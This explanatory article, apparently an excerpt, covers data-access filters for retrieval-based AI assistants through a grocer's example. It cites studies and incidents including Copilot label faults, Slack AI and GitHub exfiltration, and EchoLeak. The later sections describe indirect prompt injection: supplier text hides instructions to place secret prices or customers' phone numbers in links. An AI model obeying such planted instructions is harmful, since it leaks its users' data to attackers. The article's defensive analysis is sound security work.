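| Fixed filter | 2% | 25% | 13 | 81 |

ARBITER's accuracy was only six percentage points lower than the fixed filter's, but it leaked between four and five times as often.

The figures per 1,000 also depend on the mix of questions, and two-thirds of the test questions were forbidden. Suppose 950 of the grocer's next 1,000 questions are about fruit and 50 are about hidden records. At the same rates, the assistant would wrongly refuse about 260 of the fruit questions and leak four or five times. A competitor who sent 1,000 questions about hidden records would get about 90 leaks. Lorenzo and colleagues describe their test questions as direct requests, indirect references and borderline cases, so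 the rates don't show how the system would handle deliberate attacks.

Some of the leaks did not come from a record. The models had learned about the game in training, so one of them could describe the Conjure Animals spell to a paladin even though the fixed filter had withheld the document. This may also explain some of ARBITER's leaks. A general-purpose model has never learned what the grocer pays for oil, so his fixed filter should do better than 2%.

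The grocer could let a model remove more records after the label filter runs, but the system would then wrongly refuse some questions and answer more slowly. Lorenzo and colleagues did not measure the delay, and they acknowledge that the gap in performance may rule out their system where a company needs an absolute guarantee.

### Summaries and saved answers

Every Friday the grocer logs in and asks the assistant to summarise the week. It writes that fruit sold well but olive oil now costs £4,729 a pallet. If he saves the summary as a new record and labels it "fruit", because most of it is about fruit, the purchase price becomes public even though record 11 is still hidden.

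Software can label a summary based on its sources. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that since July 2026, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the highest sensitivity label in the data used. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, and the report was labelled "Highly Confidential" although he had not chosen a label.

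The grocer's labels are not ranked, so his software would instead have to allow only people who may read every source to read a text drawn from them, as Microsoft's FIDES does. Either method restricts a text according to its sources, so a summary of all twelve records would be hidden from customers even if it mentioned only apples. If the grocer wants a summary that customers can read, he should have the assistant write it from the fruit records alone.

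Summarising doesn't reliably remove secrets. Al Masoud and colleagues gave their redaction system summaries instead of the original text. The privacy score rose from 0.74 to 0.81, but completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.53, so the summaries lost useful facts along with the sensitive ones.

A saved answer can still contain restricted information after the label on its source record changes. Suppose record 11 was labelled "fruit" on Monday, a customer asked about it, and the software saved the answer to reuse with other customers. On Tuesday the grocer corrects the label, but the saved answer still contains the price. The software should store the record numbers of the sources with each saved answer, and delete the answer when any of those records changes. Notes that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations need the same treatment. This requires some bookkeeping, and the assistant has to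 write more answers from scratch. For a shop with twelve records, it may be easier not to save answers at all.

### A model trained on the whole database

Some companies fine-tune a model by training it further on their own documents, so that it handles their subject better. The model may then memorize text that the search would withhold. Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, using an assistant for chip designers at IBM. Some design guides are restricted, so the assistant's search uses labels to return only the documents that each engineer may read.

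They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,205 questions and answers, 900 of which another model had written from company documents. They then took 100 of those 900 questions and removed every passage that came from the source document from the retrieved text. If the fine-tuned model could still answer, it might have memorised the answer. They also trained two versions on extra examples in which the source was missing and the correct reply was "I don't know". The last column comes from 100 other questions with nothing removed:

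| Model | Similarity to the correct answer, source removed | "I don't know", source removed | "I don't know", nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 74.86% | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 76.57% | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, 10% of examples reused without the source | 66.78% | 64 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, 20% of examples reused without the source | 65.84% | 70 | 12 |

Shi and colleagues interpret the rise from 74.86% to 76.57% as a sign of some memorisation, but the evidence is weak. The original model scored almost 75% without having trained on these documents, so the score largely measures something other than knowledge of the answer. Fine-tuning also raised similarity by 2.6 points on the questions with nothing removed, so the model may just have learned the style of the answers. Other documents may also have contained the same facts, as the researchers acknowledge. Planting invented numbers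 in the training documents would give a clearer result, because a model could reproduce them only from memory.

Training the model to say "I don't know" worked for most questions, but at least 30 of the 100 still received some other reply. The training also made the model refuse up to 12 questions when nothing had been removed. A refusal doesn't show that the information is gone from the model, since a different question might still produce the answer.

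Shi and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only on data that isn't sensitive, or keeping a separate assistant or adapter for each group of users. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a shared model. This takes more work as the number of groups grows, since the company has to train each adapter and update it when the documents change. The grocer can avoid the problem by not fine-tuning, because a search can easily handle twelve records.

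### The only John Doe

The police database that Al Masoud and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to tell what a filter leaked. The answer about unpaid parking didn't name John Doe, but an attacker could still be fairly sure it was about him if the attacker already knew that the database contains only one John Doe and that the system removes names only after the search.

If the hidden name in the parking record were Richard Roe instead, the search for John Doe would not find that record, and the answer would probably change. The answer therefore depended on the hidden name, and the system leaked the connection between Doe and the parking offence. The attacker already knew that there was only one John Doe, which made him more confident but didn't tell him about the parking offence.

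Suppose the police publish a notice that a man left a car park without paying on 3 May, and a neighbour who saw Doe do it recognises the case. The notice would have been the same if the record had named Roe. The neighbour identified Doe from what he had seen, and no filter on the name could have prevented that.

The police could stop the leak in the search by removing names before they build the index, but officers who are allowed to search by name would need a separate index. Al Masoud and colleagues redact later because redaction takes a lot of resources, privacy rules change, and some rules apply only when several passages are combined.

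A published notice has to be protected differently, by including less detail. If the grocer announced that his most expensive delivery cost £4,729 a pallet, a rival who knew that oil is the only thing he buys by the pallet would learn what he pays for it. The grocer could leave out the figure, but he has to guess what his readers already know.

### A hostile record with the right label

A supplier who wants to influence the assistant can add a record about pears and correctly label it "fruit". According to Mu and colleagues, such a record must resemble the customer's question closely enough for the search to return it, and must be persuasive enough to change the model's answer.

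The label filter can make a hostile record more likely to reach the model. The grocer has 13 records, including the hostile one the supplier added, and the search returns four. If every record were equally likely to match, the hostile one would reach the model 31% of the time. After the filter removes the seven hidden records, the search returns four of the remaining six, and the chance rises to 67%.

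The supplier still can't get the purchase price this way, because the model never receives it. But he can have the assistant tell customers that the apples have sold out, or ask for their phone numbers and put them in a link to his own website. The filter protects the grocer's records, but not the accuracy of the answers or what customers type into the chat.

The grocer can read every supplier's text before he publishes it, but this takes time and delays new products. He should read the plain text that the model will receive, because a formatted page can hide words. Serpa and colleagues mention researchers at 14 universities who hid instructions in invisible white text in their own papers to get favourable reviews from AI.

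### Sending out what the victim may read

When the grocer himself logs in, the filter uses his permissions, which cover all twelve records. He asks which suppliers have raised their prices. The search returns the purchase price of oil and the description of the pears, where the pear supplier has hidden an instruction to include any purchase price in a web link. If the model follows the instruction and the grocer clicks the link, the supplier learns that the purchase price of oil is £4,729.

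The filter worked correctly here, because the grocer is allowed to read both records. An indirect prompt injection works by using the victim's permissions, so a filter based on those permissions can't stop it.

Serpa and colleagues list two incidents in which an AI assistant leaked data that the victim was allowed to read. In 2024, a message planted in a public channel of Slack, a workplace chat program, made Slack AI leak data from the victim's private channels through a malicious link. In 2025, a developer asked an AI assistant to check the open issues on GitHub, where programmers report problems with software. Hostile instructions in one issue led the assistant to publish data from the developer's private repositories. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used image addresses, also targeted data that the victim was allowed to read.

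One defence is to keep outsiders' text away from private data. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, describes a preview setting from August 2026 that stops Copilot from basing answers on external or untrusted emails. The setting is off by default. When it is on, employees can't rely on Copilot to summarise a customer's complaint or compare suppliers' quotes, and the company may have bought Copilot for such tasks.

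The grocer could have his software leave out descriptions written by suppliers whenever a search includes purchasing records. If he needs both, he can keep the assistant from sending data out by displaying its answers as plain text and giving it no access to email. He would then have to copy any order into an email himself.

### When Copilot ignored the labels

A filter can also fail because the software that applies it has a fault. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had labelled as confidential, although their data loss prevention policies were set to exclude them. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory of 3 February, quoted in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The fault let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, but does not appear to have affected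 other folders.

Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. According to The Stack, the company first logged the fault on 3 February and began to deploy a fix within three hours, but the fix was still rolling out on 19 February. By 20 February it had reached most affected systems, TechInformed reports. Some customers therefore went without the protection for about four weeks. The fault may be older, because The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was when it began or when users first reported it. Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* adds that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations it affected.

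Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement to The Stack. It said that the users had written the emails themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If so, the fault didn't leak information from one person to another. But the policy was meant to keep that text away from Copilot, and once Copilot had read it, an injected instruction could have told Copilot to send it elsewhere.

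The grocer can test for this kind of fault with a decoy, a hidden record that contains an invented phrase. A program asks for the record as a customer every day and after every software update. A broken label filter tends to fail the same way each time, so a few questions can reveal the fault, while finding one in a model might take thousands. He needs a decoy for each label and each way of searching, since Copilot's fault affected only two folders. Somebody also has to respond when a decoy appears in an answer.

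The grocer can also keep record 11 in a separate database that the customers' assistant has no password for. A fault in the filter would then expose the staff rota but not the purchase price. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros recommends a similar measure, Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. With record 11 stored separately, the grocer needs a second assistant, or an ordinary search page, to look up his own purchase prices.

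A filter that blocks a record's content can still reveal that the record exists. The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article describes a test made after the fix, in which its writer sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The writer already knew about the project, but the same reply would have confirmed its existence to somebody else. Bertram also lists citations, titles and files that users upload with their questions among the things that still leak with a policy in place. A leaked title would reveal the grocer's secret, because record 11 is titled "Olive oil, purchase price per pallet: £4,729".
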